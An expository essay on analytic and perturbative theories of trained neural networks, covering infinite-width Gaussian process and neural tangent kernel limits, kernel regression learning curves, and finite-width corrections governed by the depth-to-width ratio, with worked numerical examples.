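# Analytic and perturbative theories of trained neural networks as explanations of their behaviour

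## What these theories try to do and what would count as an explanation

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers. Engineers choose the form of the function, set the numbers at random, and then run a training procedure that adjusts them many thousands of times until the function does well on a set of examples. The finished function may label photographs, play Go or write prose, but nobody has written down the rule it follows. Analytic theories of neural networks are attempts to calculate the finished function from its form, the random starting numbers, the training procedure and the examples. Perturbative theories are analytic theories that solve a simplified network exactly and then add corrections to bring it closer to a real one. Much of the mathematics comes from physics, where researchers have long studied systems with too many parts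 to follow individually.

A calculation about a network can be correct without explaining what someone wanted explained, so it helps to settle early what an explanation must do, along with the basic vocabulary.

### A network and its training

The simplest kind of neural network is the feed-forward network, or multilayer perceptron. It consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed function, the activation function, to the sum. Most networks also add a constant, the bias, to each sum before applying the function. ReLU, a popular activation function, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, if a ReLU neuron has weights 0.5 and −1 and no bias, inputs of 3 and 1 give 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Inputs of 1 and 3 give 0.5 − 3 = −2.5,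 which ReLU turns into 0.

A network's activations are the numbers its neurons output for a given input. They change with the input, while the weights are fixed after training. The width, n, is the number of neurons in a layer, and the depth, L, is the number of layers. Starting from the input, each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before by the rule hₗ = φ(Wₗhₗ₋₁), where hₗ is the activations of layer l, Wₗ is the table of weights leading into it, and φ is the activation function, which the last layer usually omits. Theorists write the whole network as f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is all the weights.

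Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list four ingredients of a deep learning system: the architecture, the data, the task and the learning rule. The task takes the form of a loss, a number that is large when the network's outputs are bad. The learning rule includes the random starting point, or initialisation. Practitioners usually draw each starting weight from a bell curve centred on zero. They need the randomness because neurons that started with identical weights would receive the same corrections and remain identical. The variance of the bell curve is often set to a constant divided by n, the number of terms each neuron adds up, so that the sum stays roughly the same size however wide the network is.

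Training then follows gradient descent. The gradient records how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased a little, and every step moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇Loss(θₜ)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. A "network" with a single weight w and the output wx is enough to see it work. Give it one training example, where the input is 2 and the right answer is 6, and let the loss be ½(2w − 6)². The gradient is 4w − 12. With η = 0.1 and a starting weight of 1, the weight goes to 1.8, then 2.28, then 2.568, closing in on 3. The gap to 3 shrinks by a factor of 0.6 at every step, so anyone can write down the weight after t steps without running the training at all:

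wₜ = 3 − (3 − w₀) × 0.6ᵗ

That formula is a simple example of an analytic theory of training. It takes the starting weight w₀, the data and the learning rule, and gives the trained network. If the starting weight is random with an average of zero, it also gives the average over all possible starting points, 3 − 3 × 0.6ᵗ. The set of all networks produced by redrawing the random initial weights is called the ensemble, and many theories of real networks predict averages over it. In a real network, the weights in different layers multiply each other, the gap no longer shrinks by a constant factor, and no formula this simple exists.

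A theory should predict the trained network's behaviour, meaning its outputs over all the inputs it may receive. Researchers usually study behaviour by running the network on sample inputs, which works well for typical inputs and badly for rare ones. If a network does something harmful on one input in a million, a hundred thousand random trials will miss it about nine times in ten. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) give this as one of their reasons for wanting to calculate average outputs directly from the weights in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. On untrained networks with random weights, the advantage of their calculation over sampling grew as the event in question became rarer.

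### Knowing every weight is not enough

Simon and colleagues point out that anybody running the experiment can record every weight, activation and gradient, so the obstacle to a theory is complexity rather than opacity. Roberts (2021), in *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, gives the example of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, or about 700 gigabytes of numbers. Someone who has all these numbers can find out what the model will output for some text by running it, but the numbers are no help in explaining why it gave that output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) makes much the same point about the full mathematical formula of a language model, which would be complete but, on its own, useless as an explanation of what the model does in a particular context.

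In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), Roberts and Yaida say that we already know how a network computes its function, because we can read its instructions. They want a theory of why it computes that particular function rather than another, and they expect the answer to come from regularities that appear only when many neurons act together.

### Effective theories and perturbative expansions

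The model for this kind of explanation is the theory of gases. A litre of air at room temperature contains roughly 25 thousand billion billion molecules, far too many to track. Yet the ideal gas law, PV = NkT, relates the pressure P, the volume V, the number of molecules N and the temperature T (k is a constant of nature), and it is accurate for thin gases. The law leaves out where each molecule is and how fast it is going. It also assumes that molecules take up no room and do not attract each other, so users know to distrust it when the gas is dense enough for those things to matter. An effective theory is a simpler description of this kind, which keeps only the quantities relevant at a chosen level of detail and states the error it makes. Engineers had working laws of steam well before Maxwell, Boltzmann and Gibbs derived such laws from the statistics of molecules.

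In the network version, neurons take the place of molecules. A neuron in a very wide layer adds up so many signals that most of their detail is lost in the sum. In the limit of infinite width, training becomes exactly solvable, because the network turns into a kernel method, which predicts by comparing new inputs with old ones using a fixed measure of similarity. The analogy may fail because gas molecules are interchangeable, so a physicist loses nothing by ignoring individual ones, whereas training gives neurons different roles. Roberts and Yaida themselves say that training tunes the components very finely and that a useful output depends on the particular tunings. Most disputes about this approach center on whether a theory can average over neurons and still capture what training did to them.

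Real networks have finite width, so the infinite case needs correcting, and the standard tool is the perturbative expansion: a solvable case plus a series of corrections in powers of a small number. Square roots show how it works. The square root of 1 is easy, and for numbers near 1 there is a series, √(1 + x) = 1 + x/2 − x²/8 + x³/16 − …. For x = 0.1 it gives

√1.1 ≈ 1 + 0.05 − 0.00125 = 1.04875,

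and the true value is 1.04881. Two corrections were enough to bring the error below 0.0001, because each power of 0.1 is ten times smaller than the one before.

For √9, x = 8 and the terms are 1 + 4 − 8 + 32 − 160 + …. The running totals are 1, 5, −3, 29 and −131, while the correct answer is 3. Adding more terms makes the result worse because the series only converges when x is between −1 and 1. Stopping after the first correction gives 5, which looks plausible, but the correction (4) is larger than the term it corrects (1), a sign that something is wrong. Physicists call this strong coupling, where the corrections are as large as the solvable part and nobody can safely cut the series off.

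For networks the small number is 1/n or, as Roberts and Yaida argue, the ratio of depth to width, L/n. A network with 10 layers of 1,000 neurons has a ratio of 0.01. When the ratio is practically zero, the infinite-width theory is decent but the network cannot learn new internal representations. When it is small but not zero, one correction gives an accurate account. When it is large, the outputs vary greatly from one random initialisation to the next and no effective description exists. Roberts and Yaida expect most networks in practical use to have small ratios, so that the theory applies to them. Their book prints no plots, though they say they checked their formulas privately, so its quantitative claim has to be judged by other people's measurements.

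### Explaining training and explaining one network

Mechanistic interpretability instead starts with a finished network and tries to reverse-engineer it into features, which are properties of the input that the network represents in its activations, and circuits, which are sets of parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. A standard example comes from transformers, the architecture behind most language models, in which attention heads carry information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. Given the sequence A B C A B, a model should predict that C comes next. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how researchers found two kinds of head that do this together in a small two-layer transformer. One records at each position which symbol came just before it. The other, the induction head, uses those records to find where B occurred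 earlier and copies the symbol that followed. When researchers disabled induction heads, the model became worse at using its context.

This work and the analytic theories often seem to compete, partly because "why" can ask two different questions. One is why a training recipe produces networks of a certain kind, and the other is why a particular network gives a particular output. For the one-weight network above, the answer to the first is that every training step shrinks the gap between the weight and 3, wherever the weight began. The answer to the second is that the weight is 1.8, so an input of 2 gives 3.6. Both answers are correct, but neither can replace the other. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, make the same distinction and regard the question about training as more scientific, because an account of the training process applies to every model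 the process produces. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) borrows a longer list from biology, the four questions of the ethologist Niko Tinbergen, who separated the mechanism behind an animal's behaviour from, among other things, how the behaviour develops.

In practice, explaining an ensemble of networks can be quite different from explaining any one of them. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studied copies of Pythia-14M, a small language model, trained on the same text in the same order from different random starting weights. The copies got better at resolving ambiguous words along very similar paths, but the attention heads that mattered most for this skill were in different layers in different copies. A theory of the ensemble could therefore describe the growth of the skill perfectly without helping anyone find the head in a particular copy. Outputs can differ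 between copies too. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that larger models diverged and then converged again late in training, while smaller ones never converged again. Copies also agreed less on infrequent words than on frequent ones, so an ensemble average may be a poor guide to rare behaviour.

People also confuse the two requests without noticing. Biderman and colleagues describe this confusion in data attribution, the attempt to identify which training examples caused a behaviour. One method estimates an example's effect if the data were reshuffled and the model retrained, so its answer concerns the training recipe. Another estimates the example's effect on the one model produced by the actual training run. The answers can differ because data seen late in training has more influence, and papers regularly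 confuse them.

Studying only the finished network can mislead, because a structure in it may be left over from early training and no longer do anything. Naomi Saphra makes this argument in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), where she compares the practice to biology without evolution. Her example is a set of text classifiers that fell into distinct clusters depending on the random seed. Judging from the final models alone, one cluster might just have been slower to train than the other. Earlier snapshots showed that models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it over time, although some others crossed over. Saphra grants that a finished model can support simple claims, such as that a neuron responds to a certain property, and that causal claims need interventions whether one studies the finished model or its training.

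### Five tests for a usable explanation

1. It predicts something that nobody used to build it. For example, a formula derived from small networks passes if it gives the error of a much larger network before anyone trains it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, compare this to the difference between scoring well on training data and scoring well on a held-out test. Passing is not sufficient, though. Biderman and colleagues note that laboratories predict the final loss of large models quite well from scaling laws, and that one can predict by fitting a curve to past runs without knowing what drives it.

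2. It applies to the particular trained network and not only to the ensemble. For example, the average output of a thousand copies of Pythia-14M does not locate the important attention heads in the copy on somebody's computer. Mathematics as such is no barrier here. The calculation by Wu and colleagues takes the weights of one given network and averages over inputs, where most theory averages over weights.

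3. It holds for networks that learn features, meaning networks whose internal representations change during training. For example, as Zhao (2026) remarks in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a theorem about "lazy" training, in which those representations barely move, may explain why very wide networks converge without explaining feature learning.

4. It names parts whose alteration has a predicted effect. For example, the induction-head account implies that switching off those heads should damage the completion of repeated sequences much more than switching off the same number of heads at random.

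5. A person or an algorithm can use it at acceptable cost. For example, an estimate of a network's average output is of little use if computing it takes more arithmetic than running the network on enough inputs to get the same accuracy. For people, Barez and colleagues propose measuring how much better they predict the model's behaviour on new inputs with the explanation than without it.

An account of training does not need all five. It can treat the location of a head in one copy as noise and still be a good account, and it fails only if someone offers it as an explanation of that copy. Conversely, a description of a circuit found in a single network may be exactly right for that network and imply nothing about another.

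There is some disagreement about whether a general law can count as an explanation of a network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a valid mechanistic explanation to trace a step-by-step causal chain through real parts of the model, which they contrast with statistical correlations and general laws. Most of the analytic theories do not meet that definition. But they also list appeal to universal principles among the marks of a good explanation, and complain that current interpretability methods neglect it. The two positions are compatible if the causal chain is meant to explain a single network and the law is meant to explain why similar chains keep appearing.

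Naming a network's parts does not settle how it works either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite two teams who reverse-engineered the same model on the same algorithmic task and produced explanations that each appeared valid but contradicted each other.

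## The infinite-width limit, where a network becomes kernel regression

The infinitely wide network is an idealisation, but its exact solution is useful because it gives an explicit formula for the trained network in terms of its training examples. Many later theories start by correcting that formula or dropping one of its assumptions.

### Random wide networks have Gaussian outputs

Take a network with one hidden layer of n neurons and no biases:

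f(x) = (1/√n) × [a₁φ(w₁·x) + a₂φ(w₂·x) + … + aₙφ(wₙ·x)]

Here wᵢ is the list of weights into neuron i, aᵢ is the weight out of it, and φ is the activation function. Each weight starts as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The factor 1/√n keeps the output about the same size at any width, as shrinking the initial weights does in ordinary networks.

For one fixed input, the output is a sum of n independent random terms with the same distribution and mean zero, divided by √n. By the central limit theorem, its distribution across the ensemble approaches a Gaussian (a bell curve) as n grows, almost regardless of the distribution of the individual terms. The outputs for two inputs x and x′ are correlated, because every neuron processes both with the same weights. In the limit they are jointly Gaussian, and their covariance is the average of φ(w·x)φ(w·x′) over random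 w. A random function whose outputs are jointly Gaussian at every finite set of inputs is a Gaussian process.

Radford Neal derived this for one hidden layer in the 1990s. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) extended it to deep networks by repeating the argument layer by layer. If the signals entering a layer are Gaussian and independent from neuron to neuron, the sums leaving it are too. That paper took the layers to infinite width one after another, while *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (Matthews, Rowland and colleagues, 2018) let all the layers grow together.

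Only the covariance changes from layer to layer. It measures how similar the network's representations of two inputs are at a given depth. For ReLU, an exact formula gives the covariance without sampling any weights. If two inputs of equal length have a cosine similarity of 0.5 and the weight variance is chosen to preserve lengths, their similarity is 0.61 after one ReLU layer and 0.68 after two.

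Lee and colleagues then made predictions from the Gaussian process by conditioning it on the training labels. This is like drawing an enormous number of random networks and keeping only those that agree with the data. On MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), the best Gaussian processes were competitive with networks trained by gradient descent, and the trained networks came closer to the Gaussian process's accuracy as they got wider. But conditioning is a different procedure from gradient descent, so describing gradient descent took another result.

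### Why training barely moves the weights

The slope of the output with respect to the weight aᵢ is φ(wᵢ·x)/√n, so gradient descent moves each weight by an amount proportional to 1/√n. If n is 10,000, a weight that starts at a size of about 1 moves by about 0.01. This changes the output by only about 0.0001, because each weight's contribution is also multiplied by 1/√n. The 10,000 changes all push the output in the direction that reduces the error, so together they change it by about 1. The initial terms were each much larger, but they had random signs and mostly cancelled.

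Each neuron's activation therefore changes by about 1%, and by less in wider networks. The slopes barely change either, since they depend on weights that have barely moved. With constant slopes, the output is a linear function of the weights:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

where θ₀ is the initial weights. The right-hand side is still a complicated function of x. For squared loss and a learning rate below a certain threshold, the gap between the real network and the linear one shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, and this holds throughout training, according to Bahri, Hanin and colleagues (2023), in *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width*.

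A linear model's training depends on the data only through the products of its slopes at different inputs. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, gave this quantity its name. The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, is

Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′),

the sum over all weights of the slope at x times the slope at x′. It measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output at x. Jacot and colleagues proved two things about it in the infinite-width limit. It is the same for every random draw of the weights, depending only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial weights. And it stays constant during training. The lower layers do still contribute to learning, since many tiny changes there add up, but no individual neuron ends up responding to anything new.

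### The trained network as a formula

Let x₁ to x_N be the training inputs and y the list of their targets. Write K for the N-by-N table of kernel values between training inputs and k(x) for the list of kernel values between a new input x and each training input. With squared loss, one small step of gradient descent changes the output at x by

η × Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) × (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)).

In other words, each training example contributes its current error times its similarity to x. Now suppose the network's output starts at zero everywhere. After any number of steps, f(x) is a sum of similarities multiplied by some coefficients, f(x) = k(x)ᵀα. If K is invertible, training continues until the network fits its targets, which means Kα = y. So α = K⁻¹y, and the trained network is

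f(x) = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y.

This is kernel regression, which statisticians used long before anyone connected it to deep networks. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) derives the same regression from the squared loss.

The one-weight network from earlier, with output wx, is linear in its weight, so the formula should be exact for it. The slope of the output with respect to w is x, so Θ(x, x′) = xx′. The training input was 2, which gives K = 4, and the target was 6. For a new input of 1, k = 2 and the prediction is 2 × 6 ÷ 4 = 3, which matches the output of the trained network, whose final weight is 3.

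Real networks start with random, nonzero outputs. Jacot and colleagues show that this randomness adds a Gaussian term to the trained network's output, which is zero on the training inputs and averages to zero elsewhere. So k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y is the average prediction over random initializations, and trained copies of the network agree on the training inputs but vary around this average elsewhere.

Now take two training examples with targets +1 and −1 and a kernel matrix

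K = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]].

Solving Kα = y gives α = (2, −2). The coefficients are larger than the targets because the examples partly cancel each other: at the first training input the output is 1 × 2 + 0.5 × (−2) = 1, as required. A test point with similarities 0.8 and 0.3 to the two examples gets

0.8 × 2 + 0.3 × (−2) = 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0.

The matrix also determines how fast the network learns. Its two modes are patterns of labels that training fits independently of each other. The pattern (1, 1), where both examples have the same label, has eigenvalue 1.5. The pattern (1, −1), where they have opposite labels, has eigenvalue 0.5. The error in each mode shrinks as e^(−λt), where λ is the eigenvalue and t is training time, so the network learns what the two examples have in common three times as fast as what distinguishes them. The targets here are entirely in the slow mode, so the prediction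 at the test point is 0.63 at t = 2 and doesn't reach 0.95 until t = 6. With targets of +1 and +1, training would be 95% complete at t = 2.

On real data the rates can be much further apart. For 512 MNIST digits, Jacot and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalue was 0.0457 and the next 0.00108. The first mode is nearly constant, so a network learns the average label about 42 times as fast as any pattern that distinguishes digits. They also trained networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000 to learn the second mode alone. The wider the network, the more closely it followed the predicted path. The narrower ones learned faster than predicted, perhaps because their kernels grew during training.

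### An explanation made of training examples

Kernel regression explains an output by how much each training example contributed to it. In the example above, the first contributed +1.6 and the second −0.6. The explanation doesn't involve neurons, features or circuits, and at infinite width there would be little to say about them, because no neuron has a special role.

Removing an example can change the prediction by more than its own term in the list, because retraining can change the coefficients of the other examples. Subtracting the second example's contribution of −0.6 gives 1.6, but deleting the example and retraining gives a prediction of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The second example raised the output by 0.2, despite its negative term, because its presence doubled the coefficient of the first. Finding the prediction without a given example therefore requires solving the equations again.

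The formula removes the difference that Biderman and colleagues describe between an example's effect on one training run and its effect on the training recipe. Because k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y doesn't depend on the order of the examples, every run that fits the data ends at the same function, up to the random initial term.

### Which functions a kernel can learn

We can use the same mathematics to predict the error on new inputs before training the network. This requires modes defined over all possible inputs, not only the training set. Each mode φᵢ is a function with an eigenvalue λᵢ, and any target function is a weighted sum of the modes with coefficients vᵢ. If the inputs are points on a circle, for instance, the modes are waves of different frequencies.

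Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, define the learnability of a mode, which is the fraction of it that the trained model recovers on average:

Lᵢ = λᵢ / (λᵢ + κ)

The number κ is the same for all modes. With N training examples and no added regularisation, it is whatever makes the learnabilities add up to N. The model recovers modes with eigenvalues far above κ almost completely and those far below it hardly at all. More data lowers κ. (Later work reads the unlearned modes as a kind of extra regularisation.) The expected squared error on new inputs is then

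E = N / (N − Σᵢ Lᵢ²) × [Σᵢ (1 − Lᵢ)² vᵢ² + ε²],

where ε² is the variance of the noise in the labels. The square brackets contain the part of the target that the model missed, plus the noise. The factor in front measures overfitting.

The formula is an approximation meant for many modes, but a toy case with two modes shows how it works. With eigenvalues 9 and 1, one training example and no noise, κ = 3 and the learnabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, which add up to 1. The overfitting factor is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.625) ≈ 2.67. The error is 2.67 × 0.0625 ≈ 0.17 if the target consists entirely of the strong mode, and 1.5 if it consists entirely of the weak mode. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1, so in the second case training on the example increases the error, because the model fits it mostly with the strong mode.

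The learnabilities provably add up to exactly N, so no kernel is good at everything. Raising one eigenvalue can only lower the learnability of the other modes. One hard task is parity, which is telling whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones. Simon and colleagues show that, for the kernel of any fully connected network, the number of examples needed to learn parity grows exponentially with the length of the string. For 21 bits, getting the squared error below 0.25 takes at least 524,288 examples, a quarter of all possible strings.

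Sollich had already derived a version of the error formula in 2001, and several groups later rederived it with more complicated methods from statistical physics and random matrix theory. The derivation by Simon and colleagues is simpler but not rigorous, since it assumes that the kernel's features behave like independent Gaussian variables. To test the formula, they trained networks with four hidden layers of 500 neurons on artificial tasks and on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The measured errors were close to the predicted curves in all cases. They repeated one experiment at other widths, and the agreement held even for networks 20 neurons wide.

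One weakness of the formula is that it requires the modes and the target's mixture of them. For photographs, finding these takes a large numerical calculation on the same data one wants to make predictions about. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of this calculation by approximating the modes with polynomials in the principal directions of the data, the directions along which the inputs vary most. Each polynomial's eigenvalue is the product of the variances of the directions it uses, times a constant that depends on the kernel and the polynomial's degree.

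Suppose the data has two directions with variances 0.4 and 0.1, and all the constants are 1. A linear function of the first direction has eigenvalue 0.4, a quadratic function of it has 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and a linear function of the second direction has 0.1. So the model learns the quadratic function of the first direction before the linear function of the second. Karkada and colleagues computed eigenvalues this way, used the true labels to work out the target's mixture of such functions, and predicted how the error of kernel regression falls with more data on three image datasets, including ImageNet. Their proofs cover only Gaussian data, but the photographs were close enough to Gaussian for the predictions to hold.

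### More data than real networks need

In this limit a network can only reweight the random features it started with. Corrections for finite width let the features change somewhat, and a different scaling of the initial weights lets them change even at infinite width. How much frozen features hurt performance depends on the task. *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2020) gives an extreme case in which the target is a single neuron, a function of one direction in a d-dimensional input. A network with one hidden neuron learns it from about d log d examples, which is roughly 5,000 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, up to a constant factor. The corresponding kernel method cannot drive its error to zero even with d¹⁰ examples, or any other fixed power of d. The network can learn which direction matters, while the kernel gives every direction equal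 weight and so needs enough examples to cover them all.

Yet on several image tasks, kernels had come close to networks. Ghorbani and colleagues reconcile the two findings by noting that images vary mostly in their coarse, low-frequency components, which also mainly determine the label. The directions a kernel favours therefore happen to be the right ones. In their model, d₀ of the d directions carry the signal and have r² times the variance of the rest. The number of examples a kernel needs depends on an effective dimension, the larger of d₀ and d/r². Suppose d = 1,000 and d₀ = 10. If all directions have the same variance, the effective dimension is 1,000 and learning a quadratic function takes on the order of a million examples. If the signal directions have 100 times the variance of the rest, the effective dimension is 10 and a few hundred examples may be enough.

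They checked this by adding high-frequency noise to Fashion-MNIST, a dataset with 60,000 small training images of clothes. The noise makes the variance more equal across directions but preserves the coarse shapes. On clean images, a two-layer network and the kernel methods had similar accuracy. As the noise increased, the kernel methods' accuracy fell quickly, while the network's fell much less.

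Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured the gap on more realistic networks. They trained a small convolutional network (a type designed for images) to tell dogs from horses in a large set of synthetic photographs. They compared it with two kernels, the NTK of the same network at its random starting point and the NTK of its infinitely wide version. All three were trained with the same optimiser and settings, so that they would coincide at infinite width. For each, the error fell roughly as N^(−β), where N is the number of training examples. The last column is calculated from β.

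| Model | β | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | about 10 times as much |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | about 26 times as much |
| NTK of the finite network at the start | 0.185 | about 42 times as much |

A difference in β matters more than a difference in accuracy at one dataset size, because its effect keeps growing with the data. The difference also persisted when the width and learning rate changed. Networks a quarter as wide and 16 times as wide had exponents of 0.276 and 0.279. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth gave 0.262, and tripling it gave 0.333. With 4,000 training examples, widening the network at first lowered its error, then raised it towards that of the infinite kernel. Vyas and colleagues point out that the equivalence applies when the width is much larger than the number of training examples, whereas in nearly all practical networks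 the width is smaller. They studied two-class image tasks with convolutional networks and do not claim that the gap appears everywhere. Lee and colleagues' fully connected networks typically did worse than the Gaussian process, which suggests that it does not.

The kernel picture does describe the beginning of training. The real network and its initial kernel behaved very similarly for about the first 140 batches, or half a pass through the data. Their behaviour then diverged, and the network's kernel, recomputed during training, kept improving until the network had almost fitted its data.

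The kernel theory also seems to predict the order of learning correctly in some networks whose features change. Karkada and colleagues trained fully connected networks in the feature-learning regime and found that they learned the polynomials in the predicted order. So a theory that assumes frozen features may get the order right even when it is wrong about how much data is needed.

### Linearising a network that has already learned

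The failures above mostly concern the NTK at random initialization, but one can also compute it from the trained weights. When Vyas and colleagues ran kernel regression with this trained kernel on the network's training examples, it was about as accurate as the network. The change in the kernel therefore accounts for the network's advantage in accuracy. This is not a theory of training, because one has to train the network to get the kernel. Training on a modest sample and then freezing the kernel does not solve the problem, since the exponent was only 0.097 when they did so with 64,000 examples.

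Fine-tuning, in which developers continue training an existing model on a smaller and more specific dataset, is a natural place to use this, because the network already has useful features and its weights may not need to move far. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon et al.) cites papers from 2023 and 2025 as evidence that the fine-tuning of language models is nearly linear in this sense. If so, kernel regression with the pretrained model's gradients approximates the *change* that fine-tuning makes to the model's outputs. The approximation presumably gets worse the longer fine-tuning lasts and the more new material the model has to learn.

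The same approach can help trace a real model's outputs to its training data, and Simon and colleagues list this task, data attribution, among the areas where theory has begun to help practice. The similarities in k(x) are the inner products of the output's gradient with the gradients at the training examples. For a model the size of GPT-3, each gradient has 175 billion entries, and K has an entry for every pair of training examples, so any practical method has to compress the gradients and approximate the inverse of K.

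A more basic difficulty is that the final kernel depends on the training data. If developers removed an example and retrained the network, it would learn slightly different features and so have a different kernel. A calculation that holds the kernel fixed misses this part of the example's effect, which may be large if the network learned a widely used feature from that example.

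## Corrections in powers of 1/width

Real networks have outputs that are not exactly Gaussian over the ensemble, and they change their features during training. Kernel regression with a frozen kernel leaves out both effects. They shrink as the width grows, so we can treat them as corrections to the infinite-width solution and calculate the largest ones. Roberts and Yaida do this for deep multilayer perceptrons, to first order in 1/width.

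They start from the expansion that turned the infinitely wide network into a linear model, and keep more of its terms. If Δ is the change in the weights during training, the trained network is

f(x; θ₀ + Δ) = f + f′Δ + ½f″Δ² + ⅙f‴Δ³ + …

with f and all its derivatives evaluated at the starting weights. At infinite width only the first two terms matter. At order 1/n the second and third derivatives matter too, while the higher ones contribute at order 1/n² or less. This leaves two jobs: finding how f and its first three derivatives vary together over the random starting weights, and then solving for Δ.

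### How randomness builds up from layer to layer

A neuron's preactivation is the weighted sum it computes before applying the activation function. Take a single input, and suppose we know all the preactivations z₁, …, zₙ in one layer. Each preactivation in the next layer is a sum of φ(z₁), …, φ(zₙ) with independent Gaussian weights of variance C/n. It is therefore exactly Gaussian, with variance

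S = (C/n) × [φ(z₁)² + … + φ(zₙ)²].

S depends on the random weights in earlier layers, so it varies from one copy of the network to another. At infinite width this variation averages out, and the next layer is Gaussian over the whole ensemble. At finite width S fluctuates by a relative amount of about 1/√n, so the ensemble is a mixture of Gaussians with different variances, which has heavier tails than a single Gaussian with the same overall variance.

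The fourth cumulant measures the departure from a Gaussian. For a variable z with mean zero it is E[z⁴] − 3E[z²]², where E is the average over the ensemble, and it is zero for a Gaussian. The third cumulant is zero because the weights are as likely to be positive as negative, so the fourth is the first that can show a departure. Here it equals three times the variance of S. The sixth and higher cumulants are of order 1/n² or smaller, so to first order in 1/n the second and fourth determine the distribution.

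Bahri and colleagues give the rule that takes the fourth cumulant from one layer to the next. Writing V for the variance of S,

V(next layer) = (C²/n) × Var[φ(z)²] + χ² × V(this layer).

The first term is the randomness that the layer adds by averaging over only n neurons, and the second is randomness inherited from earlier layers. A small change in the variance at one layer is multiplied by χ at the next, so the inherited part grows exponentially with depth if χ is above 1 and dies away if χ is below 1.

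The constant C controls χ, and choosing C so that χ = 1 is called tuning to criticality. The term comes from physics, where a critical temperature separates the magnetic and non-magnetic phases of iron. For ReLU, χ = C/2, and the average squared preactivation also changes by a factor of C/2 at every layer, so only C = 2 preserves it. Over 50 layers, it grows about 117-fold with C = 2.2 and shrinks to about half a percent of its starting value with C = 1.8. For tanh, another common activation function, the critical value of C is 1.

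Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025), in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, prove that the value of C that is critical at infinite width also keeps every cumulant involving the NTK from exploding or vanishing exponentially with depth, to all orders in 1/n. This extends an earlier result about preactivations. They also sampled 1,000 ReLU networks of width 200 and measured the average NTK at up to 30 layers. It grew in proportion to depth at C = 2, grew exponentially for larger C, and decayed exponentially for smaller C.

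At criticality, layers neither amplify nor damp the randomness they inherit, so their contributions add up. Relative to the squared variance, each ReLU layer adds 5/n to V, and each layer without an activation function adds 2/n. The first-order correction is therefore proportional to L/n.

The fluctuations in S also make neurons in the same layer depend on each other. They share one value of S, so if one has a large preactivation, S is probably large and the others are more likely to have large preactivations too. Roberts and Yaida describe this as an interaction between neurons, by analogy with particles. The interaction is absent at infinite width, and they regard it as what feature learning builds on, because training amplifies these correlations.

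### A case with an exact answer

For a ReLU network and a single input, we can calculate the fourth cumulant exactly and compare it with the first-order value. Suppose the network has L hidden layers of n neurons, no biases, and weights of variance 2/n.

Doubling the input of a ReLU neuron doubles its output. As a result, each hidden layer multiplies S by a random factor that does not depend on the earlier layers:

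(2/n) × [ReLU(g₁)² + … + ReLU(gₙ)²],

where the g's are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The average of ReLU(g)² is 1/2, so the factor averages 1. The average of ReLU(g)⁴ is 3/2, so the variance of ReLU(g)² is 3/2 − 1/4 = 5/4. This makes the variance of the factor (4/n²) × n × 5/4 = 5/n, and the average of its square 1 + 5/n. After L layers, the average of S² is (1 + 5/n)^L times the square of the average of S.

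Dividing the fourth cumulant by the squared variance gives the excess kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian of any width. For the network's output it is

3 × [(1 + 5/n)^L − 1].

The first-order term in the expansion of this formula is 15L/n.

| Width n | Hidden layers L | L/n | Exact excess kurtosis | First-order value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 1.94 | 1.5 |
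| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.89 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | about 390 | 15 |

The two networks with L/n = 0.1 have nearly the same kurtosis, although one is ten times as wide as the other. The two networks of width 1,000 have very different kurtoses. For large n the exact formula approaches 3 × (e^(5L/n) − 1), which depends on depth and width only through their ratio. So the expansion parameter is L/n, and width alone does not determine whether the first correction is enough.

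In the last row, L/n = 1, and continuing the expansion gives successive corrections of about 15, 37, 61, 74 and 71. The corrections grow up to the fourth, so this is strong coupling. Unlike the series for √9, this one does reach the right answer, because it ends after L terms, but it takes about ten terms to get close.

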